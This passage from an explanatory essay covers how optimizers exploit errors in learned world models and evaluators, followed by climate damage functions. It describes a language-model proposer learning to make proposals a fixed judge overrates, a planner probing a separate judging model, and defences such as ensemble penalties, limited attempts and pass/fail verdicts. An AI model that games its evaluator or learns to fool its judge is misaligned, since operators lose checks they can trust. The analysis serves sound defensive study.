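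How often the errors are favourable probably varies a lot between models. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) finds that robot world models can be largely insensitive to failure, and puts one released model's optimism at about 79 percent. *Rollback* (2026) reports a more reassuring test. It replayed the actions from eight failed real attempts in its world model, five times each, and the reward model scored none of the 40 replays as a success. But that world model had been updated with the policy's real attempts, and the replayed actions had not been selected for scoring well. In a curling task, an earlier version of the model put stones in the wrong place, which changes the scores a policy learns from.

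### Two places to train a humanoid robot

*WEVO* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared training in a hand-built simulator with training in a learned video model, and tested the resulting policies on a real humanoid robot. The simulator combined a 3D reconstruction of the room with a physics engine. The video model learned from simulated recordings and from 20 real attempts at each task. Both runs started from the same policy and used the same learning method. A third run used only the real attempts.

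| Policy | Bottle into a box | Bottle into a floor basket | Basket onto a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| After training in the simulator | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| After training in the video model | 85% | 75% | 65% |
| After training on the 20 real attempts | 60% | 45% | 40% |

Each figure comes from 20 trials of a single training run. Across the three tasks, training in the simulator reduced successes from 14 in 60 to 6 in 60, which could partly be chance. The difference between 6 and the video model's 45 is too large to be chance, although another training run might give somewhat different numbers.

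Chen, Lin and colleagues call the decline "consistent with" exploitation of the visual differences between the simulator and reality, which is a fair description. Confirming exploitation would require showing that this policy's success rate rose in the simulator while it fell on the robot, but they report only the results on the robot. The experiment also does not show that learned models are safer than hand-built ones in general, because only the video model had learned from real attempts at the tasks.

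Chen, Lin and colleagues also ran the policies from the video model in the hand-built simulator at each stage of training. On the basket task, the policies got much better on the real robot while their success rate in the simulator fell substantially. Someone who relied on that simulator to check the policies would have preferred the starting policy, which succeeds 10 percent of the time on the real robot, to one that succeeds 65 percent of the time.

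### A theorem about reversed rankings

Bhamidipaty and colleagues ask when a model can avoid such reversals altogether. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average total reward of policy $\pi$, with later rewards counting for less. They call a model *exploitable* if the set of available policies contains two, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, for which

$$J_{\text{real}}(\pi) > J_{\text{real}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{model}}(\pi') > J_{\text{model}}(\pi).$$

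This asks only that such a pair exists. Nobody has to choose the worse policy, or even run a search.

Their main theorem says that a model is always exploitable under these conditions:

- The numbers of situations and actions are finite.
- The set of policies contains an open region, which means some policy that chooses its actions partly at random, together with every policy whose probabilities differ from it slightly.
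- Neither reality nor the model gives all the policies the same value.
- Reality and the model do not put all the policies in exactly the same order.

The last condition may seem to give the answer away, since two different orders must disagree somewhere. But they might disagree only about ties. Suppose the operator buys extra reserve on a share $p$ of evenings and stops the old plant on a share $q$ of nights. The real value is $10p - 4q$, and the model, which overlooks the harm from stopping the plant, gives $10p$. Consider three policies:

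| Policy | Real value | Value in the model |
|---|---|---|
| $p=0$, $q=0$ | 0 | 0 |
| $p=1$, $q=0$ | 10 | 10 |
| $p=1$, $q=1$ | 6 | 10 |

The model gives the last two policies the same value, but it ranks no pair in the wrong order. A cautious operator could use such a model by treating its ties as unknown. Wrong rankings appear once $p$ and $q$ can take any value between 0 and 1. The policy with $p=0.5$ and $q=0$ is worth 5 in both reality and the model. The policy with $p=0.51$ and $q=0.5$ is worth 5.1 in the model but only 3.1 in reality. The model ranks this worse policy higher because it includes the small gain from raising $p$ but omits the much larger harm from raising $q$.

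The proof generalizes this step. If a small change to the probabilities of any policy in the open region improves the policy in the model but worsens it in reality, the policies before and after the change form a reversed pair. If no such change exists anywhere in the region, the real and modelled values rise and fall together there. Because both values are ratios of polynomials in the probabilities, they must then rise and fall together across all policies, which contradicts the last condition.

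If the set of policies is large enough, the theorem therefore rules out a simplified model that treats some unequal policies as equal but never reverses the order of any two. It still allows some imperfect models, such as one that overstates every cost by 2 percent. That model keeps the policies in the same order and can't be exploited in this sense, so the paper's title is a little too strong.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues show that the theorem also holds for the set of all policies within any chosen distance of the best, and for policies that rarely act at random. The reversals are therefore not limited to bad policies that no optimizer would select.

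### Short lists and wrong rewards

A list of ten thousand fixed schedules contains no open region, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Schedules A and B show that a reversal can occur with only two candidates, but a particular list may contain no reversals.

Earlier work by Skalse and colleagues is somewhat reassuring about mistakes in the reward. For almost any finite set of policies, there is a reward function that orders the policies differently from the true one without reversing any pair. Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that world models have no such guarantee. Their counterexample uses three policies, one that earns the reward at every step, one that never does, and one that does some of the time. Every possible world model puts these three in the same order, so no model can give a different but harmless order. Because the models all agree, none of them can be exploited either. The counterexample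 shows that the guarantee is missing, not that short lists of policies are dangerous. Whether some simple condition would make a short list safe remains an open question.

In *reward hacking*, a policy earns a high reward by doing something the designer didn't want. Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that whenever a wrong world model causes a system to rank the worse of two plans higher, some wrong reward function would produce the same ranking in the real environment. An engineer who sees only the ranking therefore can't tell whether the world model or the reward function was wrong.

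The reward can be wrong even when the model's errors make no difference, as when the reward depends only on which action the policy takes and not on what follows. A grid operator with a perfect simulator could still choose a plan that cuts power to nursing homes if the score ignores them.

### How much the theorem proves

A reversal may cost almost nothing. Bhamidipaty and colleagues searched random examples of a small problem in which the total reward can't exceed 10. In one example, the largest reversal was 0.66, meaning that reality and the model each preferred a different policy by about that much. In another it was 4.35. The example with the smaller reversal had the larger error in its one-step predictions, 0.81 compared with 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. The size of a model's prediction error is therefore a poor guide to what a reversal will cost. (They also prove that large reversals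 can't occur if the horizon is short enough for the size of the error.)

The theorem also doesn't imply that an optimizer will end up with the worse policy. Suppose the model includes some of the harm from stopping the old plant and gives $10p - q$, while the true value is $10p - 4q$. The model still ranks some pairs of policies in the wrong order. A policy with $p=0.6$ and $q=0.5$ is worth 5.5 in the model and 4 in reality, while one with $p=0.5$ and $q=0$ is worth 5 in both. But an optimizer that searches the whole range ends at $p=1$ and $q=0$, which is also the best policy in reality. An optimizer that stops early, or that can't keep the extra reserve every evening, might still choose the worse policy from one of those pairs.

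If the model instead gives the operator a small reward for stopping the plant, because it includes the saved fuel but omits the slow restart, the same search ends at $p=1$ and $q=1$. The theorem doesn't distinguish between these two models, since both are exploitable. They differ in whether they get the direction of the effect of stopping the plant wrong, which an engineer can test by changing $q$ alone.

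Finally, the theorem covers only the ranking of policies, but the operator has to enforce a limit on risk. Model X from the earlier comparison ranked all five policies correctly, so it was not exploitable in the theorem's sense, yet it approved one that failed half the time.

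## Limiting how far a plan can exploit the model

A plan can gain from the model's errors at every simulated step, so one way to limit the gain is to simulate fewer steps. How much this helps depends on how fast the errors add up.

### How the error grows with the horizon

Suppose a plan earns a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, such as 1 for every hour in which all customers have power. A *discount factor* $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards, so that a reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as one now. The most any plan can earn is

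$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma},$$

which is 100 if $\gamma$ is 0.99. Researchers call this number the *effective horizon*.

Let $e$ be the model's one-step error in *total variation*, the largest amount by which it misstates the probability of any event at the next step. With $e = 0.01$, up to 1 percent of the probability is in the wrong place. At worst, the model gives that 1 percent to a situation that earns the maximum from then on, when in reality it belongs to one that earns nothing. This adds at most $\gamma e/(1-\gamma)$ to the plan's predicted value. The same thing can happen at every step, and adding up the discounted errors multiplies the total by another $1/(1-\gamma)$:

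$$|V_{\text{real}} - V_{\text{model}}| \le \frac{\gamma e}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

This bound grows with the square of the horizon. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that an error in the reward itself is less serious, because its effect grows only in proportion to the horizon.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the standard argument counts too much. It lets the model misplace a fresh 1 percent at every step, which after a hundred steps adds up to all the probability there is. They instead track the share of probability that is still in the right place, which is at least $(1-e)^t$ after $t$ steps. This gives the bound

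$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-e)}.$$

| Effective horizon (highest possible value) | One-step error | Standard bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |

If a value can't exceed 100, knowing that an estimate of it is off by at most 99 is almost worthless, and knowing that it is off by at most 49.7 is not much better. Lobel and Parr also construct a case in which the error equals their bound exactly, so a checker who knows only $e$ and $\gamma$ can't guarantee a smaller error. If an optimizer picks the plan that looks best in the model, that plan may fall short of the truly best plan by up to twice the bound.

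Most errors are far smaller than the worst case. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) tested a related bound on 525 artificial control problems without randomness. The bound always held. In the median case it was about 65 times larger than the actual error, but in a few cases the error came very close to the bound. The bound assumes that small differences between two situations don't grow faster than the discounting shrinks them. A power grid near collapse probably violates this assumption, because losing one plant can lead to losing others.

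A model's one-step error can also be a poor guide to its accuracy many steps ahead. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, compared two ways of training a model of a four-legged robot. One version learned to predict the next step from recorded data, while the other learned from its own predictions over several steps. On held-out recordings, the version trained on single steps was slightly more accurate one step ahead, but 368 steps ahead its error was 5.9 times the other version's.

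Shortening the horizon is easy, but it hides delayed harm. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 per hour, a blackout two days from now counts for only 0.6 percent of one that happens now. Jiang and colleagues partly got around this for robots by starting some simulated attempts near the moment when the robot usually failed, so that the model didn't have to predict everything before it. Leaving this out lowered the final success rate by only about 3 points on each of two groups of tasks. The grid operator could similarly start some rollouts at five o'clock on the coldest morning, with the stopped plants still cold. But this requires knowing which moments are critical, and such a run doesn't show how likely the grid is to reach that state.

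### The safe horizon

Reversed rankings are nearly unavoidable when an optimizer can vary its policy freely, but they need not be large. Suppose the operator can tolerate reversals of up to $\varepsilon$. A larger one would mean that reality favours one policy by more than $\varepsilon$ while the model favours another by more than $\varepsilon$. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that no such pair exists if the effective horizon is at most

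$$H(\varepsilon, \delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2},$$

where $\delta$ is the model's largest one-step error in any situation and for any action.

The proof is short given Lobel and Parr's bound. If such a pair existed, the model's errors on the two policies would add up to more than $2\varepsilon$, so at least one of them would exceed $\varepsilon$. No such pair can exist, then, if the horizon is short enough to keep every error at or below $\varepsilon$.

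If the operator tolerates a reversal worth one hour of supply, so that $\varepsilon = 1$, the safe horizons are:

| Largest one-step error | Safe horizon |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 101 hours |
| 0.001 | 33 hours |
| 0.01 | 11 hours |
| 1 | 2 hours |

A rougher rule, $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$, gives almost the same figures for small errors. Doubling the horizon requires cutting the largest error to about a quarter.

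To apply the theorem, however, the checker has to know $\delta$, the largest one-step error in any situation, including situations nobody has recorded. A test on past weeks gives only the average error over the situations that occurred in those weeks. For example, two hours after a restart in deep frost, the simulator assigns probability 1 to the old plant running, when it is certain not to be. The one-step error there is 1, so the safe horizon for the whole grid is two hours, even though the simulator was right about 99 percent of past hours.

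The operator can recover a longer horizon by forbidding that restart, since the theorem then covers only the remaining actions. This helps only with errors somebody already suspects.

*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a second version of the bound, which may be more useful in practice. This version has one term for the model's error and another for how far the new policy departs from the one that produced the data. The operator can keep the second term small by accepting only schedules that resemble past ones.

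### Marking down uncertain predictions

Instead of forbidding unfamiliar actions, the operator can lower the score of plans that use them. A common method trains an *ensemble*, several models that learn from the same data but start from different random settings. Where data are plentiful, the models tend to make similar predictions. Where data are scarce, they often differ, and the size of the disagreement serves as a measure of uncertainty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the general form of the penalized reward:

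$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a),$$

where $u$ is the uncertainty about taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\lambda$ sets how cautious the score is. For example, suppose the models predict an average saving of €90,000 for one schedule, with a spread of €50,000, and €70,000 for another, with a spread of €10,000. With $\lambda = 1$ the schedules score €40,000 and €60,000, so the less ambitious one wins.

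Two methods from 2020 made this approach popular for learning from a fixed set of records. *MOPO* (2020) subtracts a penalty, as in the formula. MOReL ends the simulated run when uncertainty passes a threshold, which keeps plans within familiar situations. A threshold is closer to what a safety check needs, because a large enough saving can outweigh a penalty. In *MOPO*'s tests, policies trained with a penalty did significantly better than those trained without one. On tasks outside the recorded data, where a penalty is most needed, penalties based on disagreement between models did worse than penalties based on the margin of error each model gave for its own prediction.

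Pessimism also has a drawback in a cold spell, when every available schedule leads to conditions unfamiliar to the model. A strong penalty then favours the schedule most like an ordinary week's, which may be a bad choice at −14 °C.

### Why the models can agree and all be wrong

The error of model $k$ in an ensemble has a part that all the models share and a part of its own:

$$\text{error}_k = b + \eta_k.$$

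Disagreement measures only how much the $\eta_k$ vary. If no record contains a restart of the old plant in deep frost, all five models may extrapolate from mild weather and predict two hours. The disagreement and the penalty are then zero, although $b$ is seven hours. The same happens if the records leave out a variable, such as which plants share a pipeline, because no model can learn it from those records.

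Optimization makes this worse because the penalty discourages plans on which the models disagree, but not plans on which they share an error in the plan's favour. The selected plan therefore tends to have a large $b$ and little disagreement.

Singh used the released code for a published model of the four-legged robot to measure how well disagreement tracks error. Over 100 steps, the two had a rank correlation of 0.90, so disagreement was a good guide to where the model was likely to be wrong. But it greatly understated the size of the errors. Only 4.6 percent of errors were within one standard deviation, compared with the roughly 68 percent expected if the spread had been the right size.

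Part of the problem was the design. The five models shared most of one neural network, so they could differ only in how they used its output. The code also gave every model the average of the five predictions as its next input, which kept their predictions from diverging. When Singh let each model continue from its own predictions, the share rose from 4.6 to 33 percent. Rescaling the spread separately for each horizon brought it close to 68 percent, but the largest errors, which matter most for a safety check, were still more common than the spread implied. Singh tested one robot with one way of walking and trained no policy, so the harm to a policy remains unknown.

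Other researchers have questioned whether explicit penalties are worth using. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that uncertainty estimates have to be accurate for the situations the new policy reaches, which differ from those in the data. It cites work that got better results by ignoring the model's uncertainty and estimating the value of actions cautiously instead. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) keeps an ensemble, chosen from a pool of 128 models by their accuracy on held-out data, but drops the explicit pessimism. These methods aim for policies that perform well on average, which is reasonable for research on robots, but an operator who has to keep the risk of a blackout below 0.5 percent needs a warning when the model is unreliable. Disagreement between the models in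 an ensemble can give such a warning, but agreement between them should not be taken as evidence of safety.

### Testing the highest-rated plans for real

Real outcomes from the right situations can correct the error that all the models share. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) describes how this works when a learning program can act in the real environment. The program goes where its model predicts a high reward, and if the prediction is too high, the new data correct it. A program that learns only from old records never gets this correction.

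Jiang and colleagues updated their video model only once, using recordings of the partly trained policy. Afterwards, the policy's success rate in the video model followed its success rate in the test environment more closely.

In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest test of what happens without such updates. They trained a language model to propose changes to how other language models are built, such as a different optimization method. Testing one change can take about 45 hours on an advanced chip, and they estimate that testing the 25,600 proposals in a typical training run would cost over $16 million. So they had a second language model predict each proposal's effect, guided by the results of 100 real experiments. Three times during training, they tested some of the proposals that the second model rated highest and added the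 measured results to its records.

They compared this with a judge that kept its original 100 records, measuring how often each judge picked the better of two proposals. Guessing would be right half the time. The accuracy of the judge with fixed records fell from 72 percent early in training to 37 percent by the end. By then, the proposer had learned to make the kinds of proposals this judge overrated, while the updated judge was still right 61 percent of the time.

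One change to an optimizer shows how this happened. The original judge predicted that it would help, scoring it between +0.7 and +1.25, but its measured effect was −1.46. The share of proposals for the relevant model family that included this change rose from 30 to 79 percent with the fixed judge, but fell to 8 percent with the updated judge after the first round of real tests.

Their choice of which proposals to test also mattered. With the same number of real experiments, testing the highest-rated proposals led to an average improvement of 17.1 on their scale, compared with 10.8 for testing proposals picked at random. The optimizer's curse is strongest among high-rated proposals, so testing them corrects errors that training would otherwise reinforce.

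But the updated judge would be far too weak for a safety check. Its 61 percent accuracy is enough to improve proposals on average over thousands of comparisons, but it is little help in deciding on a single proposal. In one of the two groups of models Lin and colleagues tested, 39 percent of the final proposals still made the model worse. They could tolerate this because a bad experiment wastes only time and money.

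A grid operator can't try out the ten highest-rated schedules in a hard frost, but can test what they have in common. If they all shut down the old plant at night, the operator can get the missing figure from one trial restart on a cold night, with other plants ready to cover for it.

### Repairing the model from people's judgements

When even a trial is too dangerous, people may still be able to see that a prediction is wrong. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes showing someone two simulated transitions and asking which is more realistic. The question must be about realism because someone asked which is better might reinforce the model's errors. In a maze, for example, they might prefer a simulated agent that passes through a wall, since it reaches the exit sooner.

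Training then makes the preferred transition more likely in the model. If $\ell(\sigma)$ is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to transition $\sigma$, the method takes the chance that a person prefers $\sigma$ to $\sigma'$ to be

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\ell(\sigma) - \ell(\sigma'))}}$$

and adjusts the model to fit the answers. To save effort, it asks mostly about situations in which an ensemble disagrees.

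Each answer carries little information. For models trained from scratch on randomly chosen questions, about a million answers were roughly as useful as 1,000 real transitions. Repairing an existing model took far fewer answers. In 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 answers raised the share of correct predictions from 87.6 to 97.2 percent, compared with 93.2 percent when the questions were random.

A program that knew the true rules gave all the answers in the experiments, so results with real people may be worse. Anyone can see that a wall is solid, but only someone who knows the old plant would object to a two-hour restart in deep frost. The experiments measured prediction errors, not whether an optimizer found fewer plans that exploit the model. The questions are chosen where the ensemble's models disagree, so errors they all share will rarely come up.

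### A judge that the planner can't query

The operator can also leave the planner's model as it is and judge the winning plan with another one. In the earlier example, about half of the winning schedule's predicted saving of €460,000 was error. A second model whose errors are just as large, but independent of the first model's, would on average give this schedule its true value, because nobody chose the schedule for its score in the second model. If the errors of the two models have a correlation of $\rho$, the second model's estimate averages

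$$€230{,}000 + \rho \times €230{,}000.$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the estimate is still €115,000 too high. Two models trained on the same records may have a correlation close to 1, even if different teams built them. A judging model therefore needs other data or another method, such as engineering equations to check a planner that learned from records. The judging model's code, data and past verdicts also have to stay out of the planner's training.

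An independent judge can still be wrong. The hand-built simulator in the humanoid robot study was separate from the video model in which the policies trained, yet relying on it would have meant choosing a much worse policy. When Lin and colleagues used the original 100 records to judge proposals from late in training with the updated judge, the verdicts were right 46 percent of the time. Keeping a judge out of the planner's reach protects it from manipulation, but it still needs fresh data about the kinds of plans it now has to judge.

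Every verdict also gives the planner some information about the judge. If the judge wrongly passes 2 percent of unsafe schedules, as in the earlier example, allowing three attempts instead of a hundred cuts the chance that an unsafe schedule passes from 87 percent to 5.9 percent. The operator can also limit the response to "pass" or "fail", since a score would show the planner which changes bring it closer to passing, but this makes honest mistakes harder to fix. A reasonable compromise is to explain the failure to the engineers, who can correct the planner's model, and to count the next schedule as another attempt.

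A short list of candidates limits exploitation earlier in the process. It helps most when the model's errors have fat tails, but it gives up some real gains when the tails are light. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) suggests that this loss can be small when the initial candidates are good. Its robot controller takes five candidate plans from a trained policy, improves each one and penalizes uncertainty. It needs 15 evaluations of the model per step, compared with 9,216 for a standard method, and it could match or beat that method on a set of 24 tasks. However, it improves each plan by calculating which changes would raise the model's score fastest, so even 15 evaluations can move a plan towards the model's errors. The operator should therefore limit how far the planner may alter a candidate as well as how many it may try.

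### The frost week with and without these limits

Without limits, the AI submits schedule B, which stops the old plant every night. Vetting B in the same simulator that the AI used for planning gives the same predicted saving of €140,000. But each restart actually takes nine hours instead of two, so the operator loses €1,330,000.

Suppose the operator applies the limits. The AI plans with an ensemble of five models, penalizes schedules on which they disagree, and may submit at most three schedules to a separate judging model. All five models learned from the same winters and predict a two-hour restart, so the penalty is zero and B still ranks first. Simulating one day at a time doesn't help either, because the error appears within nine hours.

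The judging model contains restart times from similar plants in a colder country, and predicts seven hours. The plant would then be five hours late every morning, and replacing its 300 MW at an extra €100 per MWh would turn the saving into a loss:

$$7 \times (€20{,}000 - 5 \times 300 \times €100) = -€910{,}000.$$

The judging model is wrong by two hours, but it rejects B. The AI then submits a schedule that stops the plant on six nights instead of seven, which fails for the same reason.

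Before allowing the last attempt, the operator looks at what the two schedules have in common and tests a restart on a cold Saturday before the frost week. Demand is low, so replacement power costs only €20 extra per MWh. The plant takes nine hours to restart. Replacing 2,100 MWh costs an extra €42,000, less the €20,000 saved on fuel that night, so the trial costs €22,000. The engineers then correct both models, and the AI's third schedule keeps the old plant on and turns down a newer one at night.

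| Schedule | Planner's models, before the trial | Judging model, before the trial | Reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, stops the old plant on seven nights | +€140,000 | −€910,000 | −€1,330,000 |
| Stops it on six nights | +€120,000 | −€780,000 | −€1,140,000 |
| Keeps it on, turns down a newer plant | +€40,000 | +€40,000 | +€40,000 |

After paying for the trial, the operator is €18,000 better off than with no change at all, and €1,348,000 better off than with B.

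This outcome depends on the restart times from abroad. If the engineers had copied the two-hour figure from the same manual that the planner's data came from, the judging model would have passed B on the first attempt. Nobody would have had a reason to test a restart, and the operator would have learned the true restart time only when the old plant was still cold at seven o'clock on the first morning.

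## Putting a number on predicted harm

Suppose the engineers have corrected the old plant's restart time and the simulator now predicts the effects of every schedule accurately. One schedule would certainly cause a few short power cuts across the region. Another would probably cause none, but has a small chance of causing a two-day blackout. Someone still has to decide which is worse, and to automate the check, they have to express that decision as a formula in advance. Economists have argued for more than thirty years about one such formula, the *damage function*, which estimates the economic output lost to a rise in global temperature.

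### From emissions to lost output

An *integrated assessment model* (IAM) combines a climate model with an economic model so that people can compare climate policies. The best known is DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, which the economist William Nordhaus began developing around 1990. Nordhaus (2017) reports in *Integrated Assessment Models of Climate Change* that the simplest version has only about 240 lines of code and simulates 1,000 years in five seconds.

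Barrage and Nordhaus (2023), in *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, describe a recent version, DICE-2023. It treats the world as a single economy and moves forward five years at a time. Each step works roughly like this:

1. Population, capital and productivity determine gross output, $Y$.
2. Output determines emissions, less the share $\mu$ that the climate policy removes.
3. The emissions add to the greenhouse gases in the atmosphere, which determine the warming $T$ since pre-industrial times.
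4. The damage function turns $T$ into $\Omega$, the share of output lost to warming.
5. A cost function turns $\mu$ into $\Lambda$, the share of output that the policy costs.
6. People consume part of what remains and invest the rest, which adds to the capital available in the next step.

What remains is

$$Q = (1-\Lambda)(1-\Omega)\,Y.$$

Removing all emissions in 2020 would have cost about 11 percent of output, but removing half would have cost 1.8 percent, because the cost is proportional to $\mu^{2.6}$, where $\mu$ is the fraction of emissions removed. An optimizer searches for the path of emission cuts that maximizes total welfare, with less weight on later generations. In the terms used for the grid, DICE is a world model, the path of cuts is a plan, and the damage function scores the harm.

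The damage function in DICE-2023 is

$$\Omega = 0.003467\,T^2.$$

Barrage and Nordhaus calculate the coefficient from three estimated losses at 3 °C of warming. They take 1.62 percent of output from published damage studies, add 1 percent from a study of climate tipping points, and add 0.5 percent by their own judgement for what the other figures leave out. They then divide the total, 3.12 percent, by $3^2$.

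The curve therefore depends on one point and on the decision to square the temperature. That decision is based on reviews of the research, but it greatly affects the estimates away from 3 °C. Cubing the temperature while keeping the same point would lower the loss at 2 °C from 1.4 to 0.9 percent and raise the loss at 6 °C from 12.5 to 25 percent.

### Two curves that agree on mild warming

The economist Martin Weitzman tested how much such choices matter. Weitzman (2012), in *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages*, starts from an older DICE curve, in which the share of consumption that survives warming is

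$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{T}{20.46}\right)^2}.$$

With this curve, the world loses half its consumption only at 20.46 °C of warming. Weitzman thought this far too mild and added a term that is negligible for small $T$ and enormous for large $T$:

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{T}{20.46}\right)^2+\left(\frac{T}{6.081}\right)^{6.754}}.$$

The table shows the losses from both curves, along with those from the DICE-2023 formula.

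| Warming | Older DICE curve | DICE-2023 | Weitzman's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 1% | 1.4% | 1% |
| 3 °C | 2% | 3.1% | 3% |
| 4 °C | 4% | 5.5% | 9% |
| 6 °C | 8% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 12 °C | 26% | 50% | 99% |

Weitzman chose the values 6.081 and 6.754 so that the curve gives a 50 percent loss at 6 °C and a 99 percent loss at 12 °C. Both losses are guesses, as Weitzman admits: "All damage functions are made up—especially for extreme situations."

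At 2 °C, the older DICE curve and Weitzman's differ by only 0.05 percentage points, and at 1 °C by 0.0005. Telling them apart at 2 °C with the usual level of confidence would take about 1,400 independent studies, even if each measured the true loss with a standard error of 1 point, which would be remarkably precise. Data from mild warming therefore can't show which curve is closer to the truth at 6 °C, though they can show that both are wrong.

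The choice can still decide which policy looks best. Suppose a gradual policy costs 1 percent of output and leads to 4 °C of warming, while a strict policy costs 4 percent and leads to 2 °C. Ignoring when the costs arise, the total losses are:

| Damage function | Gradual policy | Strict policy |
|---|---|---|
| Older DICE curve | 4.6% | 4.9% |
| DICE-2023 | 6.5% | 5.3% |
| Weitzman's curve | 9.8% | 5.0% |

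The predicted temperatures are the same in every row, but revising the scoring formula reverses the result. The gradual policy wins with the older DICE curve and loses with the newer one.

Evidence about extreme cases can come from outside economics. Weitzman cites a study of heat stress which found that, with 11 to 12 °C of warming, more than half of today's population would live in places where, at least once a year, about six hours of exposure to the heat could kill a person. That makes a loss of only 26 percent at 12 °C very hard to believe, even though nobody has observed an economy at that temperature. It doesn't show that the loss would be 99 percent, and it is much weaker evidence about the loss at 6 °C.

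### Pindyck's argument

The economist Robert Pindyck draws a harsher conclusion. Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy*, asks what IAMs tell us and answers "Very little." The part of the argument that concerns damage functions has five premises:

1. No economic theory determines the shape of the damage function.
2. No data cover an economy that has gone through large and lasting warming.
3. Modellers therefore choose parameters that match accepted estimates for moderate warming.
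4. The resulting formula has no meaning for warming of 5 °C or more.
5. The case for a strict climate policy depends mainly on catastrophic outcomes.

If all five are true, IAMs can't settle how strict climate policy should be. Pindyck adds that using them suggests a precision that nobody has.

Pindyck also objects, on theoretical grounds, that most IAMs assume warming lowers the *level* of output in a given year, when it might instead lower the rate at which output *grows*. Destroyed ecosystems don't come back the next year, and money spent on sea walls is not available for research or new factories. Pindyck cites a study of 136 countries over 50 years in which higher temperatures reduced growth rates but not levels. If warming cuts annual growth from 2 to 1.9 percent, output is 1 percent lower after ten years and 7.5 percent lower after eighty. After ten years, this looks just like a one-off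 loss of 1 percent, so telling these two models apart from a short record is as hard as telling two curves apart from data on mild warming.

Pindyck accepts that economists have learned a lot about farming and mortality from data on variations in the weather. But a hot summer isn't the same as decades of 5 °C warming, during which people might adapt or run out of ways to adapt.

Pindyck also describes where the accepted estimates came from. In an earlier book, Nordhaus supported his calibration by citing the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which had said that 4 °C of warming could cost 1 to 5 percent of output. The IPCC had taken that range from its survey of several IAMs. A model's agreement with the literature is weak evidence that the model is right if the literature consists partly of similar models.

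Pindyck favours a carbon tax as a kind of insurance, and doesn't conclude that governments should wait. He would replace the integrated assessment model (IAM) by asking economists and climate scientists to describe plausible catastrophes and give rough probabilities for them, much as analysts had to assess the risk of nuclear war during the Cold War.

### What the model builders answer

Nordhaus replies to the complaint about theory and data by defending *calibration*, which means setting a model's parameters from outside evidence when there are too few data for statistical estimation. Climate modelers, transport modelers and engineers all do this. One of his examples also shows that economists can learn the shape of a damage curve for a particular hazard. Damage from US hurricanes rises with roughly the ninth power of wind speed, so winds 10 percent faster do about 2.4 times as much damage.

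This is a good defence of calibration in general, but the example gives little support for a quadratic damage formula. If some component damages rise that steeply, their total could too. Nordhaus also acknowledges that damage studies generally stop at 3 °C. Barrage and Nordhaus put a "warning label" on their own formula, which they calibrated for 1 to 4 °C. They explain that temperatures in their scenarios stay in this range for the first 100 years. So the model builders largely accept Pindyck's claim about large warming but disagree with him about how much it matters.

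The 4 °C limit matters more than the warning suggests, because a policy can stay within it on the best estimate and still exceed it. In Weitzman's example, greenhouse gases at 750 parts per million would eventually cause 4.3 °C of warming in the median case, with about a 19 percent probability of at least 6 °C. Checking only the median case would miss the part of the curve that nobody has calibrated. As with the grid simulator, each run has to be checked against the model's limits.

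Weyant (2017), in *Some Contributions of Integrated Assessment Models of Global Climate Change*, attributes much of the uncertainty to incomplete science rather than to the way people build the models. That is probably right, and it is a fair answer to anyone who blames the modellers. But it doesn't help someone who has to approve a policy now, because the number is just as uncertain either way.

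Metcalf and Stock (2017), in *Integrated Assessment Models and the Social Cost of Carbon*, dispute that catastrophes are nearly all that matters. They expect ordinary warming to have large costs too, particularly in developing countries. They are also more hopeful about evidence, because researchers have begun to estimate damages piece by piece, for example by combining property values, elevation maps and simulated hurricane tracks along the US East Coast. They therefore think it misguided to abandon IAMs just as the research that could improve them is growing.

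Their best argument is about the alternatives to IAMs. A US regulator left the benefit of lower carbon emissions out of a fuel economy rule because estimates varied so widely. In 2008 a federal appeals court found this arbitrary, since the value was "certainly not zero". Leaving a harm out of a sum treats it as zero, which is also a guess, and a worse one than most. Metcalf and Stock want any replacement for IAMs to be transparent and replicable, and to include a measure of its uncertainty. A panel that follows Pindyck's advice could publish its probabilities, but it would be harder for outsiders to see why the experts chose them.

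Unlike the regulator, the grid operator can refuse to score an outcome that the formula doesn't cover.

Writing down a damage function also lets researchers see where models disagree. *Current Understanding of Economic Consequences of Climate Change* (Rising, 2024) reproduces Delavane Diaz and Frances Moore's comparison of DICE with two other IAMs, PAGE and FUND. At 4 °C, DICE and PAGE predicted a loss of about 4 percent of output, and FUND about 1 percent. FUND assumes that people become less vulnerable to climate change as they grow richer. When Diaz and Moore gave all three models the same assumption, the spread at 4 °C shrank to roughly a third of its original size. Researchers can then study whether wealth does protect people from heat and disease. Pindyck is right that modellers have a lot of freedom in choosing their inputs, but those choices can be tested in this way.

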